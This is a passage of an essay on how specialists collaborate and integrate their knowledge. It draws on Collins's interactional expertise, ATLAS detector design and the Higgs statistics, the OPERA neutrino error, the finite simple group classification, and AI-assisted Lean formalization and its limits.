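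The researchers tested this with the imitation game, the forerunner of Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) report that judges could not distinguish people long immersed in a group's language from full members, but could distinguish people without that immersion. *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes a version in which judges talked to people about colour and could not tell who was colour-blind. According to *studies of expertise and experience* (2008), the theory also predicts that blind people can pass as sighted. The reverse should be harder, since few sighted people have lived mainly among the blind.

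Collins then took the test himself, after years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. *faking versus making* reports that physicists wrote about half a dozen questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered by email without looking anything up. Other physicists read both sets of answers and could not reliably pick out their colleague.

These results call for caution because a judge who cannot tell the difference will still guess correctly half the time. If each of five judges has a 70% chance of spotting the pretender, there is still a 47% chance that no more than three will be right, which looks much like guessing. The gravitational-wave questions also excluded mathematics and laboratory work. Collins's success therefore shows that he could take part in the physicists' conversation, which is all he claimed, but not that he could have found a fault in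 their detector.

*On interactional expertise* argues that Collins weakens the concept by putting activists, sociologists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, and that a stricter definition would make it more useful. The imitation game partly answers this criticism, because a journalist who knows a field only slightly should fail it. But it cannot show how much fluency a particular job requires. A member of a funding committee may need less than Collins had, while an engineer settling a conflict between two subsystems may need more.

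### When a group needs an interpreter

In 2007, Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman combined these ideas in a classification of trading zones. They sorted them by whether the groups cooperate or one coerces the other, and by whether the groups' cultures merge or stay distinct.

| Type | Relationship | What happens to the cultures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlanguage | Cooperation | They merge into a new one | Biochemistry |
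| Fractionated | Cooperation | They stay distinct | Museum specimens, peer review |
| Subversive | Coercion | One displaces the other | The spread of McDonald's |
| Enforced | Coercion | They stay distinct | Galley slaves |

An interlanguage zone needs people who can work across the fields while the new language is forming. Later, students can learn it directly, as biochemists now do, so nobody has to translate. In an enforced zone, orders may be enough, because the stronger group doesn't care whether the weaker one understands the purpose. In a subversive zone, the weaker group eventually has to learn the stronger one's language.

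Most scientific collaborations between established fields are fractionated, and these can work in two ways. If somebody already knows what each side needs from the other and can write it into a form, a label or a file format, then an object or a procedure is enough, as it was with the genome project's quality scores. Otherwise the groups have to talk, as Chrysler and its windscreen-wiper supplier did, and they need someone with interactional expertise.

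A narrow AI tool could therefore take part in an exchange that relies on objects such as diagrams, as long as those objects are adequate. It is harder to see how the tool could recognize that a diagram omits something important. Physicists and engineers at the Large Hadron Collider deal with such problems partly by adjusting how they talk. Galison notes that the physicists leave out the theory of undiscovered particles and discuss gases, circuit failures and radiation damage. To do that, the physicists have to judge what the engineers need to know.

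### Language models as interpreters

Large language models have been trained on the literature of almost every specialty, so they seem well suited to interpreting between them. Collins's theory gives no reason to exclude them for lacking a body. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he acknowledges startling improvements in how they handle language but has doubts about where they learned it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the two sociologists' book, lists knowledge from a field's publications separately from interactional expertise, because a reader may not learn which publications specialists consider important.

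Collins and Thorne illustrate the difference with a paper that criticized the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. A physics professor wrote the paper, and one specialist called it professionally done, but every specialist Collins asked chose to ignore it. Some had never heard of the professor or the journal, and others recognized a familiar style of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking in small groups that models cannot join.

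They concede that a model might reach similar judgments from written sources alone. A program could check an author's publication record. But they object that a filter based on what physicists usually write would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists will briefly consider even a wild proposal from someone they respect. This worry is reasonable for a filter that only counts how often ideas appear, but less clearly applies to a model that can examine a paper's argument.

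In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tested how models handle an unfamiliar version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, which hold a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining box. Switching wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse and asked whether the contestant should switch. The answer from all 20 models was yes. They also asked 14 people, but excluded four whose answers lacked an explanation or disputed the original solution. The other ten all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, in which case it is better to stay with the first box.

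The contrast is striking, but the sample was small and the models are no longer current. The question also omits what the contestant wants, and assuming the usual prize is defensible. Two of the ten people got the odds wrong.

Collins and Thorne argue that the result depends on what humans have already written. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle in which the contestant could see the car through glass doors, but later models solved it. They suggest that these models had absorbed online discussion of that version, or that developers had corrected them by hand. They predict that the same will happen with the apocalypse version, though they accept that models can improve in other ways too. Solving it wouldn't show whether their explanation is right, because a model that had become better at reasoning would also solve it. New, unpublished puzzles would be a better test, and an imitation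 game with specialist judges would measure interactional expertise more directly.

Collins does not think the barrier has to be permanent, because a model that handles speech could one day sit in on physicists' conversations as he did. He and Thorne argue that even then it would lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before specialization, which Collins also lacks. They also expect machines to contribute more easily in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers share assumptions and much of the work is solving well-defined puzzles.

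A model that became a good interpreter would not be a narrow component in the ordinary sense, because it would have to learn several specialties' languages and recognize when they used the same word differently. Collins believes that human intelligence belongs to societies rather than individuals, but in his account each person draws on that collective intelligence by growing up in a society and learning its language. His view therefore offers less support than it may seem to for a system built from limited parts, since a bounded tool that only exchanges files in a fixed format has not learned a language in this way.

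## How a particle physics collaboration designs, checks and combines

Specialists who can understand one another may still disagree about what to build or believe. At ATLAS, specialists learned much of what they knew about one another's work through such disagreements, because a group that wanted to defeat a rival design first had to understand it. Once the detector was running, its physicists also had to check one another's measurements and combine several searches into one claim about a new particle.

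### Two rival projects in one collaboration

By 1992, four groups of physicists were planning detectors for the Large Hadron Collider. CERN urged them to join forces to save resources, and two of them, EAGLE and ASCOT, merged to form ATLAS. They largely agreed on what physics to do, but each had already started designing a detector and wanted to keep its own technologies.

Tuertscher and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from minutes, 128,015 emails and 108 interviews. The member institutes were legally independent, brought their own staff and money, and had only an unenforceable memorandum of understanding. A group whose design lost could leave with its staff and money. A collaboration board made the formal decisions, with one vote per institute and a two-thirds majority needed to pass a proposal, but the members had usually agreed before the board voted.

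They did most of this work in review panels, which compared the options for each major subsystem. A panel included advocates of the competing designs, ATLAS members who worked on other subsystems, and sometimes outside scientists. One physicist remembered the calorimeter panel as a kind of trial, in which two parties sent each other "nasty questions in writing" and had to answer them at the next meeting. The rival teams had based their simulations on such different assumptions that nobody could compare the results, so the panel waited for prototype tests.

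The arguments exposed effects of one subsystem on another. The technology for the inner detector would put more material in front of the calorimeter than its designers had expected. Particles would start to lose energy in this material before the calorimeter could measure it, so some calorimeter scientists proposed a design that would detect these early losses and correct for them. Groups had a selfish reason to look for such problems, since they could win support by showing that their design suited the neighbouring subsystems better than a rival's did.

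Tuertscher and colleagues use two terms to explain why this worked. One is "boundary infrastructure", the documents, tools and conventions that everyone at ATLAS could use. It included minutes, mailing lists, common simulation software and standard ways of plotting results, many of them boundary objects like the museum's specimens. A physicist in another country could use it to follow a panel's argument and join in.

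The arguments produced "interlaced knowledge", many small overlaps in expertise held by different people. One calorimeter specialist might understand a sensor that the inner detector also uses, while a colleague understands the muon group's cooling. Neither knows the whole detector, but each can spot certain conflicts between two groups that neither group would otherwise notice. A single well-informed manager could also spot them, but the overlaps at ATLAS did not depend on any one person, and nobody had planned them.

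### Choosing the muon spectrometer

The panel for the muon spectrometer began work in July 1993 with three competing technologies. Their advocates gave presentations, but the panel asked few searching questions. When someone raised an issue again, the panel pointed to the answer in the minutes of an earlier meeting.

Some of the best criticism came from outside the panel. The spectrometer needed fast trigger chambers, which help decide whether a collision is worth recording, and slower precision chambers, which measure a muon's path. The trigger chambers would have to measure the muon's position in a second direction to within a few centimetres, so it seemed that the precision chambers need not measure that direction at all. A scientist who was not on the panel emailed its members to say that the requirement for the trigger chambers was correct, but that the conclusion about the precision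 chambers was unjustified and would have unwelcome consequences.

ATLAS's elected spokesperson also warned the panel that the rest of the collaboration had a right to know what it was doing, but the panel carried on as before. In December it recommended one of the technologies with little explanation, and supporters of the others revolted. A closer look showed that the recommended design was slightly better on paper, but the panel had overlooked serious problems, such as the difficulty of manufacturing and installing the chambers precisely enough. The rival teams knew of these problems and had tried to address them in their own designs.

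The collaboration board rejected the recommendation, the only time it overruled a review panel. In February 1994 the opposing groups entered arbitration, which included a "conclave" with an independent chair. By April the whole muon community had agreed on a new concept that used the best features of all three technologies. It chose the trigger chambers in September, and ATLAS submitted its technical proposal for the whole detector to CERN in December. The muon group kept adjusting the layout until 1997, when its detailed design report was approved.

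### When the magnet shrank

In late 1994 the subsystem groups agreed on provisional interfaces so that they could work in parallel. They included tolerances, which they called envelopes, because they expected to have missed something.

The original magnet design had 12 coils and an inner bore of 10 metres. To reduce cost and risk, a working group recommended eight coils and a bore of 9.4 metres. This left only about 90% of the original space for the subsystems inside, so ATLAS set up a task force with members from all three main subsystems and told them to consider the whole detector, not to represent their own groups.

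The task force made room for the inner detector's cables and cooling pipes by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer. But some of the cables then passed close to power supplies, whose magnetic fields created noise in the signals. Shielding solved the noise problem, but it also gave particles more material to hit, which disturbed the calorimeter. Nobody had listed these dependencies when the groups divided up the work.

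Knowledge gained in earlier arguments helped with later problems. The inner detector's engineers planned to cool it with binary ice, a liquid containing ice crystals, because it removes heat very well. Scientists from other subsystems had learned enough about the inner detector to warn that this coolant could harm the performance of their own equipment. A task force then examined the risks more closely, including water leaks, and proposed an evaporative system that also needed less material.

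### Measuring the value of an argument

Tuertscher and colleagues tested their account on 2,419 ATLAS documents. They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that compares texts by their patterns of word use, to measure how closely each group's documents matched terms such as "because", "therefore" and "due to". The calorimeter group's documents scored high from the start, while the muon group's scored low at first and rose after the revolt.

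To measure interlaced knowledge, the researchers inferred each scientist's areas of expertise from the topics of documents the scientist had co-authored. They identified 456 areas and linked two areas whenever someone in a group knew both. A network's density is the share of the 103,740 possible links that exist. Around 1994 the calorimeter group's network was denser than the muon group's and had more links to other subsystems. By about 1998 the difference was much smaller.

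The calorimeter group also had fewer and shorter delays. Unexpected technical problems delayed 9% of its design tasks, with an average delay of 2.7 months, compared with 14% and 6.7 months for the muon group.

These figures are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The two groups built very different equipment, and the muon chambers may simply have been harder to develop. A document that often uses "because" can also contain bad reasoning. The timing is a problem too, since the database of delays began in 1997, when the muon group was already justifying its choices about as much as the calorimeter group. If the muon group's early failure to justify its choices caused the delays, the effects must have lasted for years. The muon revolt is better evidence, because critics could name particular problems that the panel had missed.

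### How ATLAS checks a result

Once a detector is built, the collaboration has to decide whether to believe what it seems to show, and the scale makes this hard for any individual to judge. *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (Hoecker, 2026) reports that the collaboration currently has about 6,000 members from 248 institutes in 41 countries, including 2,900 scientific authors, 1,200 doctoral students in physics, and 1,300 engineers and technicians. Electronics and computers immediately discard all but one collision in 20,000, so every analysis depends on decisions that other people have built into the detector.

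A result normally starts with a small team inside a larger physics group. The team documents its methods in an internal note, and reviewers from elsewhere in ATLAS question them. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the whole collaboration can comment on a draft before it goes to a journal. The paper lists its authors alphabetically. The 2012 paper on the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors. Most could not have checked every step, so each was largely vouching for colleagues and the review procedure.

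Blinding is one of the most useful parts of this procedure. In a blind analysis, the team chooses which collisions to count before it looks at the region where the signal might appear. Physicists who can see the result while choosing may favour choices that make an interesting bump grow, even if they don't intend to deceive. If random variation has a 0.135% chance of producing a certain excess, a team that tries 20 independent ways of selecting the data has a 2.7% chance of seeing at least one excess that large.

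*Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (2012), the ATLAS collaboration's report of the Higgs discovery, describes two versions of this. Teams searching for decays into photons or into four electrons or muons tuned their methods on simulated data, then fixed them before looking at the 2012 data. Another team, searching for decays into W bosons, hid the data for possible Higgs masses between 110 and 140 GeV. (A proton's mass is just under 1 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.) The team looked at the hidden data only after its predictions had matched control samples, which contained mostly known processes.

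The 2011 data had shown an excess around 126 GeV, so the physicists already had an idea of where to look. That made the 2012 data a cleaner test, and those data alone showed an excess of 4.9 standard deviations.

### Combining the evidence for the Higgs boson

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, in one of several ways, called channels. Each channel gave ATLAS a different kind of evidence. In the photon channel, theory predicted only about 190 Higgs decays among some 59,000 candidate events, but the detector measured photon energies precisely enough for those decays to form a narrow bump. The four-particle channel had few events but little background. In the W channel, neutrinos escaped the detector, so the team could see an excess of events but couldn't measure the particle's mass precisely.

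ATLAS combined the channels with a joint likelihood, a function that gives the probability of all the observed data under a particular hypothesis. The key quantity is the signal strength μ, which is 0 if there is no Higgs boson and 1 if the boson produces exactly the number of events that theory predicts. If category i has an expected background of bᵢ and an expected signal of sᵢ, the expected number of events is μsᵢ + bᵢ. For independent categories with observed counts nᵢ, the simplest joint likelihood is

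L(μ) = P(n₁ | μs₁ + b₁) × P(n₂ | μs₂ + b₂) × …

where each P is a Poisson probability, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. Comparing μ = 1 with μ = 0 in one category gives

L(1) / L(0) = e^(−s) × ((s + b) / b)^n

The table applies this formula to the published counts for the four-particle channel near 125 GeV, ignoring the uncertainties in s and b.

| Particles detected | Expected signal (s) | Expected background (b) | Observed (n) | L(1) / L(0) |
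|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four muons | 2.09 | 1.25 | 6 | 45 |
| Two muons and two electrons | 2.29 | 2.07 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Four electrons | 0.90 | 1.53 | 2 | 1.03 |

The ratios multiply to about 194, so these counts are about 194 times as probable with a Higgs boson as without one. If we first add the event counts across categories, we get 13 events against an expected background of 4.85, and the ratio is only 73. Adding the counts discards the information that most of the excess came from the cleanest category. The real analysis also used the mass of each event and fitted μ instead of testing only two values.

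The same principle applies across channels. Physicists express the strength of an excess in standard deviations, which reflect how rarely the background alone would produce it. By convention, five are enough to claim a discovery. ATLAS reported these figures:

| Channel | Greatest significance | Mass at that point (GeV) | Signal strength at 126 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photons | 4.5 | 126.5 | 1.8 ± 0.5 |
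| Four electrons or muons | 3.6 | 125.0 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| W bosons | 2.8 | 125.0 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| All channels | 6.0 | 126.5 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |

A quick way to combine independent significances is to add them in quadrature:

√(4.5² + 3.6² + 2.8²) = √41.05 ≈ 6.4

This is higher than the published result for several reasons. Each channel's figure is taken at the mass where its excess is most significant, but a single particle has only one mass. Adding in quadrature also allows each channel its own signal strength, while the joint fit requires one value for all of them, and the photon excess was larger than the others. The full combination also included weaker channels, such as decays into tau particles and bottom quarks, which could lower the common value.

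The channels also share some sources of error. If ATLAS has misjudged how many collisions took place, the predictions for every channel are wrong in the same direction. The joint likelihood therefore has one parameter for each shared source, common to the channels it affects. Allowing for uncertainty in the energies of photons and electrons reduced the final significance from 6.0 to 5.9 standard deviations. The chance that background alone would produce an excess at least this large is about 1.7 in a billion.

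Adding in quadrature can also underestimate the combined significance. Based on theory, ATLAS expected significances of 2.5, 2.7 and 2.3 in the three channels. These add in quadrature to 4.3, but the expected significance for the full combination was 4.9. The full combination included more channels and used a slightly different mass for two of the three.

ATLAS searched a wide range of masses, which made it more likely to find an excess somewhere by chance. Correcting for a search from 110 to 600 GeV reduces the significance from 5.9 to about 5.1 standard deviations, still above the 5 conventionally required to claim a discovery.

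Once the teams have supplied their data and models, a program can do the fitting, but deciding which uncertainties have a common cause is harder. ATLAS used five shared parameters for the energies of electrons and photons, and separated errors in muon measurements by the part of the detector they came from. A wrong choice could make the same mistake count as several independent pieces of evidence, so the physicists who made these choices had to understand both the detector and their own analyses.

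### The neutrinos that seemed too fast

In September 2011, OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had sent these very light particles through 730 km of the Earth's crust, a distance that light covers in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which would make them faster by one part in 40,000. The reported significance was about six standard deviations, similar to that of the Higgs result the next year.

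OPERA analysed more than 15,000 neutrino events blind, using outdated timing corrections that hid the result until the end. Blinding could keep the physicists from steering the analysis towards a result they wanted, but it could not reveal a fault in the equipment. Every arrival time depended on the same clock, so collecting more neutrinos reduced the random error in the average but could not correct an error in the timing.

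Most physicists doubted the result, and some members of OPERA declined to sign the paper. The collaboration asked outsiders to look for mistakes and kept checking its own equipment. Over the winter it found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully screwed in. The bad connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which set the detector's clock late and made the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, shifted the timing by about 15 nanoseconds in the opposite direction. Together the two faults explained almost all of the anomaly.

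A neighbouring detector, LVD, helped to confirm this. Some muons produced by cosmic rays pass through both detectors, so physicists could compare the two clocks using old data. They found that OPERA's times had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed wrong until late 2011.

Other measurements tested the claim directly. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, timed neutrinos from the same beam with a separate detector. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, repeated OPERA's own measurement with a beam set up for the purpose. Neither experiment found neutrinos travelling faster than light. The OPERA collaboration also revised its 2011 paper, which has the same title as its 2012 paper and now gives an arrival time consistent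 with the speed of light.

A program could have compared the muon times in 2008 and raised an alarm, if anyone had thought the comparison worth making. People looked for a fault because the result contradicted relativity, one of the best-tested theories in physics. If the loose cable had produced a believable result, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The Higgs search had a stronger safeguard from the beginning because a second detector at the collider, CMS, had the same aim and a fundamentally different design. In the 2011 data, ATLAS and CMS found excesses of 2.9 and 3.1 standard deviations in the same range of masses, and a loose cable in one detector could not have produced both.

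### Was there really no integrator?

Although no single systems integrator directed the design of ATLAS, other people supplied much of what one would have provided:

- The elected spokesperson drew attention to problems, as with the muon panel, and arbitrated when groups asked for help.
- Coordinators connected the working groups, and an executive board reviewed schedules, money and staff.
- Task forces examined problems that crossed subsystems, with instructions to put the whole detector first.
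- CERN pushed rival projects to merge and provided a permanent institution with experience of large experiments.
- Physicists with a broad common training could read one another's simulations and question designs outside their own specialty.

None of these people could simply give orders. The spokesperson had no formal authority over scientists who answered to their own institutes, and working groups could only make recommendations. Still, people were looking after the project as a whole, even if it had "no integrator".

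Hoecker also describes more formal management than the early design story may suggest. A project office coordinates technical progress, schedules, costs and risks, independent experts review milestones, and a board of funding agencies approves budgets. Construction still cost about 15% more than the 475 million Swiss francs originally agreed. Hoecker accepts that industrial project management can clash with academic culture but considers it essential. He also thinks expert reviews too rarely recommend stopping or restructuring a weak project, which is a likely weakness of a system that relies on consensus.

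The design history of ATLAS supports the weaker claim better than the stronger one. Bounded tools could circulate the documents, count the votes and fit the joint likelihood. But the muon panel had documents, meetings and a board that would vote on its recommendation, and it still lacked serious argument. The critics who supplied that argument understood designs other than their own. An AI system could perhaps do the same, but it would have to learn enough about a neighbouring subsystem to find a problem nobody had asked it to look for.

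## Proofs that no one person has checked

ATLAS could combine several imperfect pieces of evidence for the Higgs boson because a weakness in one channel did not ruin the others. But in a mathematical proof, one false step can undermine everything that depends on it. If a proof consists of 500 articles, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that all 500 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Mathematicians who assemble a proof from many people's work therefore need either good reasons to trust one another or a way to check everything. The classification of finite simple groups depended on trust for decades, while the Equational Theories Project used a computer program to check each contribution.

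### A complete list of simple groups

A group is, roughly, a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in succession has the same result as doing one of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The group of cube rotations breaks down into three simple groups of two elements and one of three (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24).

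The classification lists every finite simple group. Each is a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of 16 families of Lie type, or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Much of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

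In 1954 Richard Brauer suggested identifying simple groups through their involutions, which are transformations that undo themselves when repeated. A half-turn of the cube is an involution, and its centralizer consists of the rotations that give the same result whether they come before or after it. The centralizer of a half-turn about the vertical axis contains 8 of the cube's 24 rotations, namely the four about that axis and four half-turns about horizontal ones. A centralizer is usually much smaller than the whole group, but it can be enough to identify the group. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from some of the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements. A group with an even number of elements must contain an involution, so Brauer's approach could cover all finite simple groups except those cyclic ones.

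Daniel Gorenstein turned these separate strands of research into one programme at a series of seminars in Chicago in 1972. The mathematics magazine Plus describes him as the coach of the team. The programme divided the possible groups into three main cases:

- groups with few independent involutions that commute with one another;
- groups in which the centralizer of some involution contains a piece closely related to a smaller simple group;
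- groups that resemble those of Lie type built with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

Mathematicians could assume that they were studying the smallest simple group missing from the list, so every simple group inside it was already known. This assumption worked rather like an interface between teams, because each team could use the list for smaller groups before the others had finished. Other mathematicians had to show that each sporadic group existed.

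### The missing case and the ageing experts

Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. According to doc.surf's *Classification of finite simple groups*, he was wrong because he had incorrect information about the quasithin groups, which are roughly the smaller groups in the third case. Gorenstein had the best overview of the classification, but he had relied on work he had not checked, a clear case of epistemic dependence. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on the missing case and published a 1,221-page proof in 2004. Aschbacher then wrote that, to his knowledge, this closed the last gap, so the classification was a theorem "(for the moment)".

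In 2015 Scientific American reported that Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, then aged 66 to 71, might be the only living people who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. The articles would remain in libraries, but a reader who found a flaw might not know which later arguments relied on the faulty step or how to repair it. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had begun writing a better organized proof, which had reached seven volumes by 2018, long after Gorenstein's death.

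Solomon had studied the proof throughout his career and did not know whether anyone had read all of it. The classification therefore supports the weaker claim, at least if understanding the whole requires following every step. But a few people understood the strategy and how the parts fit together, and their colleagues feared losing that knowledge.

### Twenty-two million small questions

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try out new ways of doing mathematics with many people and machines. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 contributors worked out which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern magmas, which are sets with a rule, written ◇, for combining any two elements into one. The commutative law, for example, is x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project included every law that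 uses ◇ at most four times, which gave 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications to check.

One of the easiest is whether law 41 implies law 46:

Law 41: x ◇ x = y ◇ z

Law 46: x ◇ y = z ◇ w

Suppose law 41 holds, and pick any element a. Substituting a for x shows that a ◇ a equals every product in the magma. So x ◇ y = a ◇ a = z ◇ w, which is law 46.

One counterexample is enough to refute an implication. Let x ◇ y be the average of the numbers x and y. This operation is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2 and 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

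Many answers follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reversing the order of every product in a true implication also gives a true implication. Contributors therefore had to prove only 10,657 implications and refute 586,925, together less than 3% of the total. One magma could refute many implications at once. About 37% of the implications turned out to be true.

The contributors mostly did not know one another, and some were not academics. Organizers posted tasks online, and anyone could claim one by leaving a comment. Software made sure that only one person held a task at a time. In Tao's earlier experience with open collaborations, organizers had kept track of the tasks by hand. The contributor then submitted a proof in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs written in a formal language). Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, tests whether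 every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If a step failed, the submission could not go into the shared collection. People also reviewed submissions but did not have to find every logical error themselves.

Lean checked computer-generated proofs in the same way. Automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, handled large numbers of implications, and other software translated their output into Lean. The project also had to prevent contributors from adding unproved assumptions. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) had stated the classification in Lean using an axiom that allowed proofs to be omitted. That was a reasonable shortcut for writing definitions, but the same axiom would let a contributor "prove" anything. The Equational Theories Project therefore checked that its proofs used only a small set of trusted axioms.

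### What people still had to do

The project finished its main task in April 2025. Its organizers had chosen the problem partly because it was easy to divide, and participants could develop different techniques for different parts of it. Unlike most mathematical problems, this one was already stated as 22 million separate questions.

People also had to invent methods where the automated searches failed. Around two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest, showing that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months, and several contributors wrote its Lean proof of just over 4,000 lines. Participants also turned some computer proofs into readable arguments and wrote plans precise enough for others to formalize. Neither people nor programs could resolve one question about finite magmas or its mirror image.

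Some discoveries came from looking beyond the assigned questions. While studying law 1485, participants noticed that every finite magma they found that satisfied it had n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n. They have not proved that this always holds. Lean can check a proof that such a pattern holds, but someone first has to notice the pattern and think it worth proving.

The Lean kernel is a very narrow tool, so its success is some of the best evidence for the stronger claim, though only for one part of integration. It can verify that thousands of pieces are logically sound without understanding what they are for. Like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, it also gives useful feedback before the whole proof is finished.

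### When AI writes the proof

AI systems have since taken over much of the writing of formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent, which alternated between generating a proof with a language model and checking it in Lean, solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

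In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community, one participant thought that formalizing the classification of finite simple groups would be hopeless for people but a good challenge for AI. In October 2026 Axiom announced that it had formalized the proof. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the agents started from a blueprint and followed the original proof, so people had already made the main divisions of the problem.

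Axiom found 34 notable places where it had to depart from the published arguments. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon, two of the ageing experts who were still available, to get round the problem using a new theorem that built on Solomon's research from 1976. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself was true. The flaw in the proof had apparently gone uncorrected for 40 years.

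Agents can also divide up some of the work themselves. When Axiom formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, it gave its agents only a partial hierarchy. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta quotes an Axiom employee who says the agents found their own tasks and identified work they could do in parallel. The pages they were translating already had a detailed logical structure, which presumably made the work easier to divide than an unsolved problem would be.

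The most thoroughly checked of these AI-assisted results is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The communities reported several checks:

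- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The last check matters because Lean itself has had bugs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published a record of his verification. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

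Alpöge admitted that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is an extreme case of a result that nobody fully understands. It is much weaker evidence for the stronger claim that specialists can be integrated without a general mind, because Claude is a general-purpose model, not a collection of narrow specialists.

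### Whether the computer checked the right thing

A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of at least 3. Someone might write in Lean that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy this equation. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would accept the statement as properly written but would reject any proof of it.

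Experts can spot that mistake in two lines of code, but to be sure what the statement of the classification of finite simple groups means, they would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proved it. If a definition picked out the wrong group, the real one would normally be missing from the list, and the statement would be false. A definition that was too broad could go undetected, because extra groups on the list make the theorem easier to prove.

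The code can also fail to match the paper that comes with it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 results with accompanying Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, had a similar problem. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that about ten thousand cooperating agents found it in under four days. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thought the Lean code reflected a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models might have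 found two different proofs.

Even when the code and the paper agree, someone has to judge the theorem's significance. OpenAI described one of its results in theoretical physics as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, objects that the construction has no Higgs field and therefore has nothing to do with the Standard Model. A proof checker cannot settle that argument, because it tests what follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions describe the particles physicists observe.

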